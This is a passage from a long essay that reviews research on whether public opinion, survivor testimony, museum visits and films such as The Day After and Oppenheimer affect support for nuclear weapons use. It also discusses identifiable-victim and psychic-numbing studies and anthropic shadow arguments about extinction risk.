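The effects on government employees were far too large to be due to chance. The parliamentarians' advice shifted by 16 points, as British officials' did, but with only 103 parliamentarians, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The change in what they expected of the prime minister fell well short of it. Other researchers had found a similar 16-point shift when they told Israeli legislators what the public thought of striking Lebanon.

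Public opinion mattered less after an enemy had used nuclear weapons. In the second crisis, North Korea hit an aircraft carrier group and the port of Busan with two nuclear missiles. Support for nuclear retaliation was 9 to 11 points higher when the public favoured it, but the difference was statistically significant only among British government employees. Officials may think they must respond to a nuclear attack whatever voters want.

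The third crisis was a war in which Pakistan had used four small nuclear weapons on Indian troops. Participants estimated how likely India's prime minister was to retaliate with nuclear weapons, and their estimates rose by 13 to 25 points when Indians supported doing so. Participants thought foreign voters had at least as much influence as voters in their own country.

The participants were mostly working officials recruited online, not ministers, and an 81 to 19 poll split is a clearer signal than most governments get. The experiment still answers the critics' main objection, at least for first use. It also shows that public opinion can remove a restraint as well as supply one. A third of the government employees saw no poll, and their answers generally fell between those of the other two groups. In the 1950s, Eisenhower and Dulles treated opinion only as an obstacle, but an adviser who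 read the Mashhad results before a real crisis could reasonably tell a president that voters would forgive him for a nuclear strike.

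## Studies of people who heard survivors, visited the museum or watched the films

Hearing a survivor, walking through the Hiroshima museum or watching a two-hour film is a much stronger experience than reading a survey scenario. Campaigners rely on such experiences to change minds, but few researchers have measured whether they do. A 2026 review by the psychologist Astrid Kause and colleagues, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Nuclear Risk Research Gap*, found only 256 empirical papers since the 1980s on the risk from nuclear weapons. Psychologists largely abandoned the subject after the Cold War. Political scientists have written most of the recent papers and mainly ask about policy.

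Most studies of real exposure also lack random assignment. People usually choose whether to watch a film about nuclear war, and those who watch may already have held different views from those who don't.

### Survivors in American classrooms

Hibakusha Stories, a New York organisation, takes survivors of the atomic bombings into high schools. In May 2015 it brought nine survivors to the city for about 50 meetings at schools and other venues, according to Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *A-bomb survivors share their accounts with U.S. high school students* (2015).

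Takashi (2018), in *How have A-bomb survivors' testimonies influenced American high school students?*, observed the programme in 2014 and 2015 and analysed survey answers from 1,014 students. The detailed figures come from two talks at the Calhoun School in New York. Shigeko Sasamori, one of the scarred young women who had come to the city for surgery in 1955, spoke in 2014, and Lee Jong-keun, a Korean survivor, spoke in 2015. Afterwards, students said whether their views about atomic bombs and survivors had changed.

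| Speaker | Students | Changed a lot | Changed a little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shigeko Sasamori, 2014 | 58 | 9 (16%) | 29 (50%) |
| Lee Jong-keun, 2015 | 49 | 13 (27%) | 16 (33%) |

About six in ten students in each audience reported some change, but most of them called it small. When Takashi asked what had changed, many said they had not known the real impact of the bomb, so the talks may work partly by correcting mistakes, as Koch and Wells's descriptions did.

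These figures are weak evidence that testimony builds restraint. A student who has just listened to an elderly survivor may feel rude saying that nothing changed. The question is also too broad, because someone could feel more sympathy for survivors and still approve of a nuclear strike in a future war. Takashi's summary mentions no survey before the talks and no comparison group of students who had not heard a survivor. The results show that students thought the talks had affected them, but not how much their views changed or whether the change lasted until the end of term.

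### Children at the Hiroshima museum

Many Japanese children first see evidence of the bombing on a school trip to the Hiroshima Peace Memorial Museum. Some wait outside because they are too frightened to go in. The museum is considering a separate exhibition for children, and a psychologist on its review committee studied how children respond to the current one.

Kamite (2026), in *Children's Psychological Responses to the Hiroshima Peace Memorial Museum Exhibits*, questioned 29 schoolchildren from Hiroshima in July and August 2025. Unlike Takashi, Kamite questioned participants before the visit as well as straight after it, and again about a month later. Straight after the visit, the children were sadder and more afraid, and had less energy and motivation. About a month later, all of these had returned to their earlier levels. The children valued peace and life highly both straight after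 the visit and a month later.

These findings do not establish that the lesson stays after the feelings fade. The children's regard for peace and life seems to have been high already, as one would expect in a city where peace education is part of growing up, so there was little room for the museum to raise it. For many of them, the month after the visit probably also included 6 August, when the anniversary of the bombing fills the news. Nor does valuing peace necessarily mean opposing nuclear weapons, since many people who believe in deterrence value peace too.

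The differences between age groups are more informative. Elementary school children reacted strongly to the exhibits and imagined the same thing happening to their own families. A month later they tended to remember the exhibits before going to sleep, and some had nightmares. Elementary and junior high school students were inclined to avoid a second visit. High school students were more likely to want one, and they had thought more about how radiation harmed people long after the bombing. *The Day After* (Chavez, Hamilton and Keilin, 1986) reports that American psychologists had expected age to matter in much the same way for a television film about nuclear war.

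The study had only 29 children across three levels of school, so each age group was very small. Kamite also warns that the participants may have been unusually interested in peace studies. Still, the nightmares suggest that graphic evidence may drive away some of the people it is supposed to teach. The museum's planners are considering letting children choose whether to see the most disturbing exhibits.

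A 2026 conference paper directly examined whether the museum changes visitors' attitudes towards nuclear weapons, and concluded that the effect depends on how they already interpret the history. This is plausible, since a visitor can be horrified by the exhibits and still agree with Stimson.

### The Day After

The best-studied film about nuclear war is *The Day After*, a work of fiction that the American network ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983. In it, Soviet missiles hit the area around Kansas City, and people in nearby Lawrence, Kansas, try to survive the aftermath. About 100 million people watched it, according to *‘Remember! It's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012), a history of how audiences received the film. Brandon Stoddard, the executive behind it, wanted to show ordinary people's lives rather than the president's bunker. The film-makers turned down government help after the Defense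 Department insisted that the script blame the Soviet Union for the war.

The telephone helplines were mostly quiet after the film, although almost everyone had expected it to have a large effect. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, a halt to building more nuclear weapons, had got advance copies and organised viewing parties. Conservatives had warned of public hysteria. Some psychiatrists had advised people not to watch alone, and doctors in the freeze movement had kept the next day free for distraught viewers.

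Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran random national telephone surveys on the evening of the broadcast, before and after it aired. They found no transformation in views of armaments or nuclear war. They also examined messages to the White House, Congress, ABC and antinuclear groups, and found no sign of a new movement. The only surprising result was a rise in support for President Ronald Reagan.

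A few hours left little time for other news to affect the results, so this was a fairly good test of the broadcast's effect. But it could detect only an immediate change, and Americans had already been hearing about the film for weeks. If the publicity had changed their minds before the first phone call, the study would have missed it. Support for a freeze also had little room to rise. Overpeck cites polls from 1982 in which as many as eight in ten people backed one.

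*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film's broadcast and the same people again afterwards. The second survey found changes in how much people thought about nuclear war, how they felt about it and how likely they believed it was. They thought survival less likely and wanted it less. They also felt less able to do anything to prevent a war, but were more likely to say they intended to try.

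Many of these changes appeared in people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak concluded that the controversy around it had caused some of them. This seems right, although the arrival of American missiles in Western Europe and the collapse of arms talks with the Soviet Union in those weeks might also have affected everyone. Intentions to act increased more among viewers, which is better evidence that the film itself had an effect. But viewers had chosen to watch it, and they may not have acted on their intentions.

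The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The film and its publicity seem to have changed how people felt about nuclear war and what they expected from it, but not which policies they supported.

Steyaert (1985) had predicted that the film would make viewers less inclined to act, because it would frighten them without offering any clear way to remove the danger. Schofield and Pavelchak found that viewers did feel helpless but were no less inclined to act. One explanation may be that there are two kinds of fear of nuclear war. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, draws on a 1986 study of American high school seniors by Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman, which distinguished frequent worry about nuclear war from despair, the belief that annihilation is likely and humanity will not survive. The two were uncorrelated. Worried students took more interest in politics, while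 despairing students took less. A film that produced both could easily leave overall political activity about the same.

Powell also points out that Americans' sense that nuclear war was imminent had peaked in 1982, the year before the broadcast. The film did not reverse the decline that followed. Existing fears may partly explain its enormous audience.

Viewers' existing beliefs also shaped how they interpreted the film. Overpeck describes two families that a television news programme followed. The Bartons, who supported the freeze, thought the film would wake up complacent people, while the Levys, who believed in deterrence, thought it was propaganda to make Americans disarm. Both families saw the same message in the film but disagreed about whether it was good. Six months later, one high school senior said the film had something to do with a decision to vote on the nuclear issue. Another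 student called it a flop and said his friends had talked about it for only a few days.

### What Reagan took from the film

Reagan saw the film before the public did. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October, he calls it "powerfully done" and says it "left me greatly depressed", a more direct account of a reaction than any in the minutes of Eisenhower's meetings. Writers who think the film helped to end the Cold War often quote that reaction, but they less often quote his conclusion that the country had to do "all we can to have a deterrent" and see that there was never a nuclear war.

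The film thus strengthened Reagan's commitment to the policy he already had, and his administration set out to use it to defend that policy. On 18 November Reagan wrote that the film was "anti-nuke" propaganda but that "we're going to take it over" and present it as a reason to carry on. Secretary of State George Shultz said on ABC straight after the broadcast that the unacceptability of nuclear war had been the basis of American policy for decades. Two days after the broadcast, Reagan told reporters that the film "didn't say anything we didn't already know". These efforts may have contributed to the rise in his support, though Crossen and colleagues' surveys began before anyone could have heard Reagan's own remarks.

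People disagree about whether the film later changed policy, but Reagan's tone towards the Soviet Union certainly changed. The Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan* summarises the historian Beth Fischer's argument that the administration completely reversed its Soviet policy in ten weeks. On 31 October 1983, a senior official, Kenneth Dam, described the Soviet Union as the greatest possible threat to global security. On 16 January 1984, Reagan gave a televised address about the two countries' common interests.

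Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023) credits the film with helping to shift Cold War strategy. Stimson Center's *The Canonical Affirmation* says, a little more cautiously, that it is hard to name a television programme with a more dramatic effect on public and presidential awareness of nuclear danger. Overpeck, however, finds no immediately noticeable effect on foreign policy. Reagan still insisted on placing new missiles in Europe and wanted faster work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, his planned missile shield.

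Other events that autumn could also help explain Reagan's change of tone. In early November NATO practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, which alarmed some Soviet leaders. An article held by the National Security Archive attributes much of the change to the exercise, which it says made Reagan realise how threatening his rhetoric looked from Moscow. In the diary entry where he planned to take over the film, Reagan also described the Soviets as "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to reassure them, and recorded a "most sobering" briefing that day on the American plan for nuclear war.

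The order of events makes it unlikely that the film was decisive. Reagan watched it three weeks before Dam's hostile speech, and he had already said in an April 1982 radio address that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The film probably strengthened a horror he already felt. That horror was compatible with a bigger arsenal, a missile shield and, later, arms reductions, so something other than the film must have determined which he pursued and when.

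### Oppenheimer in Italy

Forty years later, Christopher Nolan's *Oppenheimer*, a film about the physicist who led the design of the first atomic bombs, raised similar hopes among supporters of disarmament. Political scientists tested those hopes in Italy, which is widely believed to host American nuclear weapons. They surveyed 1,003 people in April 2023, before the film's release, and another 1,095 in September, after it.

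Simply comparing viewers with everyone else would have been misleading, because they were younger and better educated.

| Answer in September 2023 | People | Average age | With higher education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had seen the film | 214 | 38 | 51% |
| Planned to see it | 674 | 45 | 39% |
| Did not plan to see it | 207 | 47 | 27% |

The researchers tried to correct for this by matching viewers with people who had not seen the film but were similar in age, education, politics and other respects. They also tried giving some people's answers more weight, so that the two groups were similar overall. Both methods work only for differences that the survey recorded. If viewers were also more interested in history, for example, and the survey didn't ask about that, the bias would remain.

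The other method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much two groups change over time. Suppose support for arms control rose by ten points among viewers between April and September and by four points among non-viewers. The extra six points would be the film's estimated effect, assuming both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The April and September surveys covered different people, so the researchers had to predict which April respondents would later see the film. They also had to drop several questions from this comparison because of translation mistakes in the April questionnaire.

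Neither method showed that the film shifted support for withdrawing American weapons from Italy or for letting nuclear weapons spread. Matching also showed no reliable effect on approval of nuclear use. Viewers were somewhat more supportive of arms control negotiations, by roughly 4 to 8 percent on a seven-point scale. But this result was fragile, as it was statistically significant in 51 of 90 slightly different versions of the difference-in-differences analysis.

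They also compared the people who planned to see the film with those who did not. Neither group had seen it, so after the corrections their views should have been about the same. But their views on arms control differed significantly in around 35 percent of the versions of the analysis. Either the corrections did not fully work, or publicity had influenced the people who planned to see the film before they saw it. Schofield and Pavelchak had run into the same problem with *The Day After*.

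*Oppenheimer* is a poor substitute for survivor testimony. It follows the physicist who led the work to build the bomb, and critics complained that it left out Japanese perspectives and showed too little of what happened in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Hearing a survivor might still change people's views on nuclear use, even though the film did not.

### The trial nobody seems to have run

A randomised trial could separate the effect of testimony from the views people already held, but nobody seems to have published one on hibakusha testimony. The closest study is a small test of written information, Faber's *Findings From An Educational Survey About Nuclear Disarmament*, which recruited 172 people in 2026 through university mailing lists, flyers and a table in Harvard Square. Before answering the questions, some participants read about the history and humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons,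 some read about the weapons' current state, and the rest read nothing.

The three groups gave much the same answers. Those who read the humanitarian material thought abolition slightly more likely, but the difference was marginally significant, and one such result among several questions could easily occur by chance. With fewer than 60 people per group on average, the survey could have missed a moderate effect. Support for a promise never to use nuclear weapons first was already strong in every group, which left little room for an increase. Koch and Wells found that written descriptions of injuries had a large effect, but they asked about a particular strike, while Faber asked about general policies. Opinions about a particular strike may be easier to change.

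A randomised trial of survivor talks would not be especially hard to design. Researchers have already randomly assigned students to watch a film about abortion and found that it increased support for legal abortion. A programme like Hibakusha Stories could randomly assign schools to hear a survivor in the autumn or the spring. Every school would still get its talk, and the spring schools would serve as the comparison group until then. Around 50 meetings, as in May 2015, might be enough to detect a fairly large effect.

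The survey should come some months after the autumn talks, because Kamite's participants lost their sadness and fear within a month. Most students will agree that the bomb is wicked, so the survey should also include a more revealing question like Sagan and Valentino's, in which sparing a foreign city means that thousands of American soldiers die.

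## Identifiable victims, availability and psychic numbing

Campaigners who have a survivor speak to an audience usually assume that one person's story moves people in a way that a death toll cannot. Psychologists have three explanations for why this might be true. People may give more help to one identifiable person than to a group (the identifiable victim effect). They may judge an event more likely when they can easily think of an example (availability). Their feelings may also not grow in proportion to the number of people harmed (psychic numbing).

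These explanations predict different things about testimony. If its power comes from the identifiable victim effect, a survivor who adds statistics to the story should move people less. If it comes from availability, testimony should make nuclear war seem more likely, and a frightening film could do the same. Psychic numbing predicts that people who hear only totals will react to two million deaths much as they would to a hundred thousand, so describing the victims would matter most in very large disasters. Dickert, Kleber and colleagues (2016) propose in *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect* that identifying a victim and changing the number of victims work through different mental processes, which is some reason to keep the explanations separate.

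### One girl or three million children

In 1987 a toddler known as Baby Jessica fell into a well in Texas, and the public sent more than $700,000, yet charities struggle to raise money for thousands of starving children. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports a series of experiments on this difference, run at a university in Pennsylvania.

An experimenter paid people five one-dollar bills to fill in a survey about technology. Each person then got a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others gave statistics, for example that food shortages in Malawi affected more than three million children. People put their donations in a sealed envelope, so their choice was private.

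| What the letter contained | Study 1 | Study 1, after a lesson about the effect | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 | $2.38 |
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 | $1.14 |
| Rokia and statistics | – | – | $1.43 |

People who were taught that they tend to react more strongly to a specific person than to statistics gave less to Rokia and no more to the statistical victims. Adding the statistics to Rokia's letter also reduced donations. In another experiment, people who had just done arithmetic gave less to her than people who had just described their feelings, but the same exercises made no difference to donations for the statistical victims. If testimony worked this way, a museum that put the number of dead beside a survivor's portrait would weaken the portrait's effect.

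The experiments were small, with 121 people split into four groups in Study 1. The letters also differed in how much a donation could achieve. Readers of Rokia's letter were told that the money would go to her, whereas five dollars can't do much for three million children. And although Rokia should arouse more sympathy under the theory, people in Study 1 did not report significantly stronger feelings after reading about her.

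An earlier study avoided some of these problems. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) asked people to donate toward a house for a poor family. Some read that the charity had already selected the family and others that it would select one later, but neither group learned anything about the family. People gave more when the family had already been selected. Nobody can yet say whom a future war or accident would kill, so if the finding holds, a campaign to prevent one starts at a disadvantage even when photographs play no part.

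### The replications

In 2016, two researchers combined the results of 41 comparisons between identified and unidentified victims. On average, identifying the victim raised giving by about a tenth of a standard deviation. This means that if you picked one donor at random from each group, the one who had read about an identified victim would have given more about 53 times in 100. The effect was about twice as large when the appeal identified a single person, and it seemed to disappear or reverse when the appeal identified a group.

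Even that modest average may be too high. In 2024 Maier and colleagues published an attempt to replicate the Rokia experiments, and FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists it as a failure. Identifying the victim explained essentially none of the variation in donations, and the upper end of the plausible range was only 0.3 percent. Maier and colleagues also reanalysed the 41 comparisons to allow for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and the average effect fell almost to zero. One study in that set, with 12,802 participants, found almost no effect.

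Replicability-Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* objects to the reanalysis's statistical method, which can pull estimates of real effects towards zero. That is a good reason not to treat the reanalysis as proof that the effect doesn't exist, but it doesn't explain why the replication failed or why the largest study found so little.

Other large studies have also found little support for the identifiable victim effect. In 2019 researchers repeated a well-known Israeli experiment with 1,835 Americans, who read about either one sick child or eight and said how much of an imaginary five dollars they would donate. Neither the number of children nor their names and photographs made a difference. Many people offered the full five dollars, so the limit could have hidden a small effect. But people did offer less when the children had Russian names and nationality than when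 they were American. This difference by nationality is discouraging for the nuclear taboo, because the victims of a nuclear strike would nearly always be foreigners to the people approving it.

Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024), in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, ran five studies with a total of 7,996 people. In one, a kindergarten asked for money to buy Christmas presents for 20 poor children, and some appeals included a picture of a girl. People who saw her offered $64 on average and those who did not offered $73, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding her name and story did not increase the offers. In an appeal for childhood cancer treatment, a letter from bereaved parents brought in less than a plain description of the hospital's work. The pictures and stories still changed how people felt.

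These donations were imaginary, whereas the money in the Rokia experiments was real. But using real money doesn't seem to bring the effect back. UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* reports that the effect also failed to replicate in field experiments and in a study whose methods a journal had approved before the results were known.

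Current evidence suggests that identifying one victim changes people's feelings but has little or no effect on what they give, so the case for testimony should not rest on the Rokia study. These results may not apply to testimony, however, because a survivor may speak to a class for an hour, while a charity letter takes a minute to read. Giving money is also different from opposing a nuclear strike, and some research on support for policies has found that people respond more to groups than to individuals. In Koch and Wells's study, descriptions of nuclear injuries greatly reduced approval of a strike without naming any victims.

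### Why the first deaths count for more

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton used the term "psychic numbing" to describe how Hiroshima's survivors had shut off their feelings to keep going among the dead. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who worked on the Rokia experiments, applies it to people far from any disaster who can't feel the difference between large numbers.

He explains this with a curve from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. The curve shows how bad people feel as the number of deaths rises. It climbs steeply at first, because one death feels far worse than none. It then becomes nearly flat, because each further death adds to the feeling, but less than the one before.

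Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the badness people feel grows with the square root of the number of deaths.

| Deaths | How bad it feels | Average weight of each death |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 0.003 |
| 2,000,000 | 1,414 | 0.0007 |

On this curve, two million deaths feel about four and a half times as bad as a hundred thousand, although twenty times as many people die. If saving the only person in danger is worth 1, saving one person while 87 others remain in danger is worth only about 0.05.

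People also seem to judge lives saved as a share of a total. In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues describe a 1997 finding that people would rather save 4,500 lives out of 11,000 than 4,500 out of 250,000. Slovic thinks that in some cases the curve eventually turns down, so that people care less about a larger disaster than a smaller one. That is a much stronger claim than saying it flattens.

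Simple prompts can correct some of this. Moche and colleagues asked some people how much they would give to one child before asking about all 20, and average offers rose from $47 to $90. That is still far less than 20 times what people would give one child, but it suggests that testimony could help without relying on the identifiable victim effect. A survivor's story could give listeners a sense of what one death was like, which they could then try to multiply by the number of people killed.

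### A smaller bomb beside a larger one

Slovic and colleagues surveyed 2,957 Americans in the autumn of 2024 to look for numbing in decisions about nuclear war (*When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Texas National Security Review, June 2026). Respondents considered Sagan and Valentino's hypothetical war with Iran, in which a nuclear strike on a city would spare the army a ground campaign with heavy losses.

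Each participant read one of 14 versions. The strike would kill either 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians. The number of American troops who would die without the strike ranged from 100 to 40,000, and two versions gave no number.

Overall, 31.6 percent preferred the strike that would kill 100,000 people to continuing the ground war. Support was only four percentage points lower, at 27.6 percent, for the strike that would kill 2 million, twenty times as many.

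Numbing could explain this, but so could a taboo or a wish to punish, and an average doesn't show which motives people had. Someone who thinks nobody should ever use nuclear weapons will refuse both strikes, however many people would die. Some supporters wanted to punish Iran and did not regard its civilians as innocent, so a higher death toll gave them no reason to object.

The results for different numbers of American troops are more informative. Just over a fifth of people supported each strike when 100 soldiers were at risk, but when 40,000 were at risk, half supported the smaller strike and 36 percent the larger one. People evidently considered the number of Iranian deaths when they could weigh it against a large number of Americans. One participant thought killing 100,000 foreigners to save 40,000 Americans was acceptable but killing 2 million was not.

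Slovic and colleagues also tested the curve more directly. In one pair of versions, a strike reduced American deaths from 8,000 to zero, and in another, from 20,000 to 12,000. Both strikes save 8,000 soldiers, but in the square-root example, saving them is worth 89 in the first case and only 32 in the second. Consistent with the curve, fewer people supported the strike that left 12,000 soldiers to die.

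Later in the survey, everybody learned that the military could choose between two targets in the city. A strike on one would kill 100,000 people and a strike on the other 2 million. They could still choose the ground war instead.

| Strike people saw first | Support at first | Smaller strike, when both were on offer | Larger strike, when both were on offer | Total support for a strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
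| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 28.2% | 4.0% | 32.2% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 34.9% | 5.1% | 40.0% |

Both groups now had the same three options, but support for using a nuclear weapon was nearly eight points higher among people who had started with the larger strike. After thinking about killing 2 million people, they saw killing 100,000 as moderate. In that group, 169 people who had chosen the ground war switched to the smaller bomb. One of them hated thinking this way but wrote that it was "kind of like a bargain".

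Comparison did not affect everyone the same way. Across the two groups, 59 people who had first chosen a nuclear strike changed their minds after seeing both. Some said they had come to think that soldiers accept the risk of dying and civilians do not.

*The Compassion Fade Effect* (Meier, 2025) summarises laboratory studies in which donors gave more to small groups when they saw a single request but preferred large groups when they compared several. In the Iran survey, the same sensitivity to numbers made a nuclear attack look merciful. A president choosing from a list of strikes could easily make the same comparison, and an adviser who wanted a small strike could make it look merciful by listing a huge one next to it.

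The experiment did not include testimony, so nobody knows whether a description of 100,000 deaths would have stopped the 169 people who switched. Slovic and colleagues recommend using stories and simulations to make nuclear harm vivid to decision-makers. They also believe that the "visceral memory" of Hiroshima and Nagasaki helped stop American leaders from using the bomb in Korea and Vietnam, though the minutes of Eisenhower's meetings on Korea offer little support for this.

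### The photograph of Alan Kurdi

A famous photograph can do what the Rokia letter apparently can't, at least for a few weeks. On 2 September 2015, Alan Kurdi, a Syrian boy of about two, drowned when his family tried to reach Greece in a small boat. A picture of his body on a Turkish beach spread worldwide within hours. By then, the war in Syria had killed hundreds of thousands of people.

In a 2017 paper on iconic photographs, Slovic, Daniel Västfjäll and colleagues tracked donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees. In the week after the photograph appeared, the fund received more than a hundred times as many donations a day as in the week before, and about 55 times as much money. Donations began to fall in the second week, and most of the increase was gone after about six weeks. Internet searches about Syria and refugees rose and fell in much the same way.

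A hundredfold jump within days is hard to explain without the photograph, but the photograph probably wasn't the only cause. In the same week, thousands of refugees set out on foot from Budapest towards Austria, and Germany let them in.

This result seems to contradict the failed replications. Part of the explanation may be that almost everybody saw the picture, saw others reacting and heard appeals for money in the same few days, whereas participants in an experiment read a letter alone. Researchers also study Alan Kurdi's photograph because it was an exception. Pictures of other dead Syrian children had circulated for four years without much effect. The photographs from Halabja are a similar exception, so these cases are weak evidence that the next terrible picture will produce the same response.

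Loewenstein and Small (2007) write of the "vicissitudes of sympathy", and a surge of six weeks is short by political standards. Some of the giving lasted longer, however. The number of people who signed up to give monthly to the Swedish Red Cross rose about tenfold, from roughly 100 in August to more than 1,000 in September, and nearly all of them were still giving in January. They had set up regular bank payments, so their donations could continue after they stopped feeling upset.

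### Disasters that nobody remembers

Availability affects how likely a disaster seems, regardless of how people feel about its victims. In a 1973 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman read out lists of men's and women's names. When the women on a list were more famous than the men, most listeners thought it contained more women, although it contained slightly fewer. They had judged the size of each group by how easily they could recall its names.

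This shortcut usually works, because common things are easier to remember. It fails when something else makes an event memorable, such as heavy news coverage or having happened recently. It also fails for rare events. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 1 percent a year since 1945, the chance of getting through those 81 years without one would still have been about 44 percent. Somebody who judged the danger by what they could remember would think it close to zero, and a lifetime without a nuclear war would not correct the mistake.

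A recent disaster produces the opposite error. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove long distances because they were afraid to fly. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads over the next year as a result. Memories of disasters also fade in a fairly regular way. The economist Justin Gallagher found that more Americans buy flood insurance after a local flood, but that the share with insurance drops back to its old level within about nine years, even though the risk of flooding has presumably not changed.

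On this account, survivors of Hiroshima keep the 1945 bombing easy to recall, and nuclear war may come to seem less likely after they die. Fiction such as *The Day After* might partly replace their effect, even though it depicts a war that has never happened. But a greater sense of danger does not automatically lead to restraint, as Reagan's reaction to that film showed.

People have no catastrophic AI accident to remember yet, so the availability heuristic predicts that they will worry too little now. After a first disaster, it predicts that they will worry a great deal about that kind of disaster and perhaps neglect worse ones that look different.

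### Turning a feeling into a rule

How long people stay upset may be a poor measure of testimony's effect, because norms do not depend on everyone feeling horror all the time. Treaties, military manuals and inspectors can keep a rule in force long after most people have stopped thinking about the reasons for it, so the emotion may need to last only until somebody writes the rule.

British policy after Alan Kurdi's death fits this argument. Five days after the photograph appeared, Prime Minister David Cameron promised to take up to 20,000 Syrian refugees over five years. Public attention had moved on by the end of the autumn, but the programme continued and reached its target in 2021. Although Swedes had donated generously, Sweden reintroduced border checks that November and passed a stricter asylum law the next year because its government thought it could not cope with the number of arrivals.

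The effect of outrage also depends on when it comes. Diplomats were already drafting a treaty when Halabja was attacked, so the outrage could build support for it, whereas the outrage over the 2017 gas attack on Khan Shaykhun produced only a missile strike. Legislators can sometimes act quickly after individual deaths, as they have in regulating some AI chatbots. An international treaty usually takes years, much longer than the six weeks or so that Swedish donors stayed generous.

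Rules written in a hurry after a disaster can be bad ones, because people overweight whatever has just happened. It is safer to draft the rules in calm times and wait until politicians are willing to pass them. Campaigners who do this still need a disaster, or something that feels like one, to make politicians willing.

Slovic and colleagues end with a similar argument, calling for "institutions and decision processes that do not rely on memory or rationality alone". They want every list of nuclear options to include a real non-nuclear one, and they want time for advisers to disagree before anyone gives an order. They also want more than one person to make the decision.

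## Why extinction leaves no survivors to testify

Memories of Hiroshima are fading, but a disaster that killed everyone would leave no memories at all, so it could never produce the kind of evidence that helped to stigmatise the bomb. The argument runs as follows:

1. Testimony needs a harm that some people live through.
2. It needs a record that other people can hear, read or look at.
3. It needs a future in which those people can decide not to let the harm happen again.
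4. Human extinction would leave no survivors, nobody to read a record and no later decisions to make.
5. So nobody can ever have testimony about it, before or afterwards.

This rules out testimony about extinction but not other kinds of evidence, and many of the catastrophes people fear would leave survivors. Testimony about some of those catastrophes could still fail at the third step. If people survived but permanently lost power over their future to a dictatorship or AI systems, there would be many witnesses, but nobody could act on what they said.

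### What survivors find in their past

The argument also has a statistical version. People often estimate the risk of a disaster by counting past ones, but they can count only those that left somebody to count them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) called the missing part of the record the "anthropic shadow". *Anthropic Shadow* deals mainly with natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

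Suppose a supervolcano has probability P of erupting in some period, and humanity survives an eruption with probability Q. People can be alive at the end of the period either because nothing erupted, which has probability 1 − P, or because they survived an eruption, which has probability PQ. The chance that survivors find an eruption in their past is therefore PQ/(1 − P + PQ).

In Ćirković and colleagues' example, the chance of an eruption (P) is 0.5 and the chance that people survive one (Q) is 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets, 500 have no eruption and another 50 have one that people survive. Only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9 percent, have an eruption in their past, although the true chance was 50 percent. Survivors who relied on the record would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that nobody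 should trust historical estimates of events certain to kill everyone.

*SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, an essay critical of anthropic shadow reasoning, describes a popular version in which surviving the Cold War is not evidence of anything, because nobody would be here to notice if the world had ended. But even a full-scale nuclear war would probably have left some people alive. If such a war had a 50 percent chance of happening and humanity had a 90 percent chance of surviving it, observers would find the war in their past 47 percent of the time instead of 50. The anthropic shadow therefore does little to explain why there has been no nuclear war since 1945.

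In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that the effect does not distort estimates of risk even for much deadlier events. A long history without extinction is evidence that the danger is low, which cancels out the bias. To illustrate with invented numbers, take a million dangerous planets, where a supervolcano erupts in half of all periods, and a million safer ones, where it erupts in one period out of eleven. On both kinds, each eruption has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone.

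| | Dangerous planets | Safer planets |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Still inhabited after eleven periods | about 1,400 | about 391,000 |
| Still inhabited, with exactly one eruption in the record | about 540 | about 38,600 |

Survivors on a dangerous planet find one eruption in eleven periods on average, as the formula implies. But very few dangerous planets have survivors. Among people who find one eruption in their record, those on safer planets outnumber those on dangerous planets by about 72 to 1. Someone who finds one eruption would therefore be right to guess that the true rate is about one in eleven.

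Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history and would have existed whatever happened here. She can obviously treat the lack of fatal eruptions as evidence that they are rare. Thomas argues that an Earthling with the same facts should reach the same conclusion, even though the Earthling could not have survived to observe a fatal eruption. Philosophers still dispute one premise, which concerns how people should reason about chances when the outcome affects how many people exist.

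If Thomas is right, as the example suggests, people can learn a good deal about old dangers from having survived them. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If the natural risk of extinction had been 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would have been less than one in a million. But nearly all of those years passed before anyone had nuclear weapons or AI, and Thomas accepts that there is little evidence about catastrophes that would come from a new technology. For those dangers, the main problem is that the record is short, and it would be just as short for the Martian.

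Ćirković and colleagues suggest looking for evidence that a disaster on Earth could not have erased, such as the asteroids astronomers count through telescopes. Nobody can count future technologies that way, so people who worry about them have to rely on calculation and imagination.

### Fear as a duty

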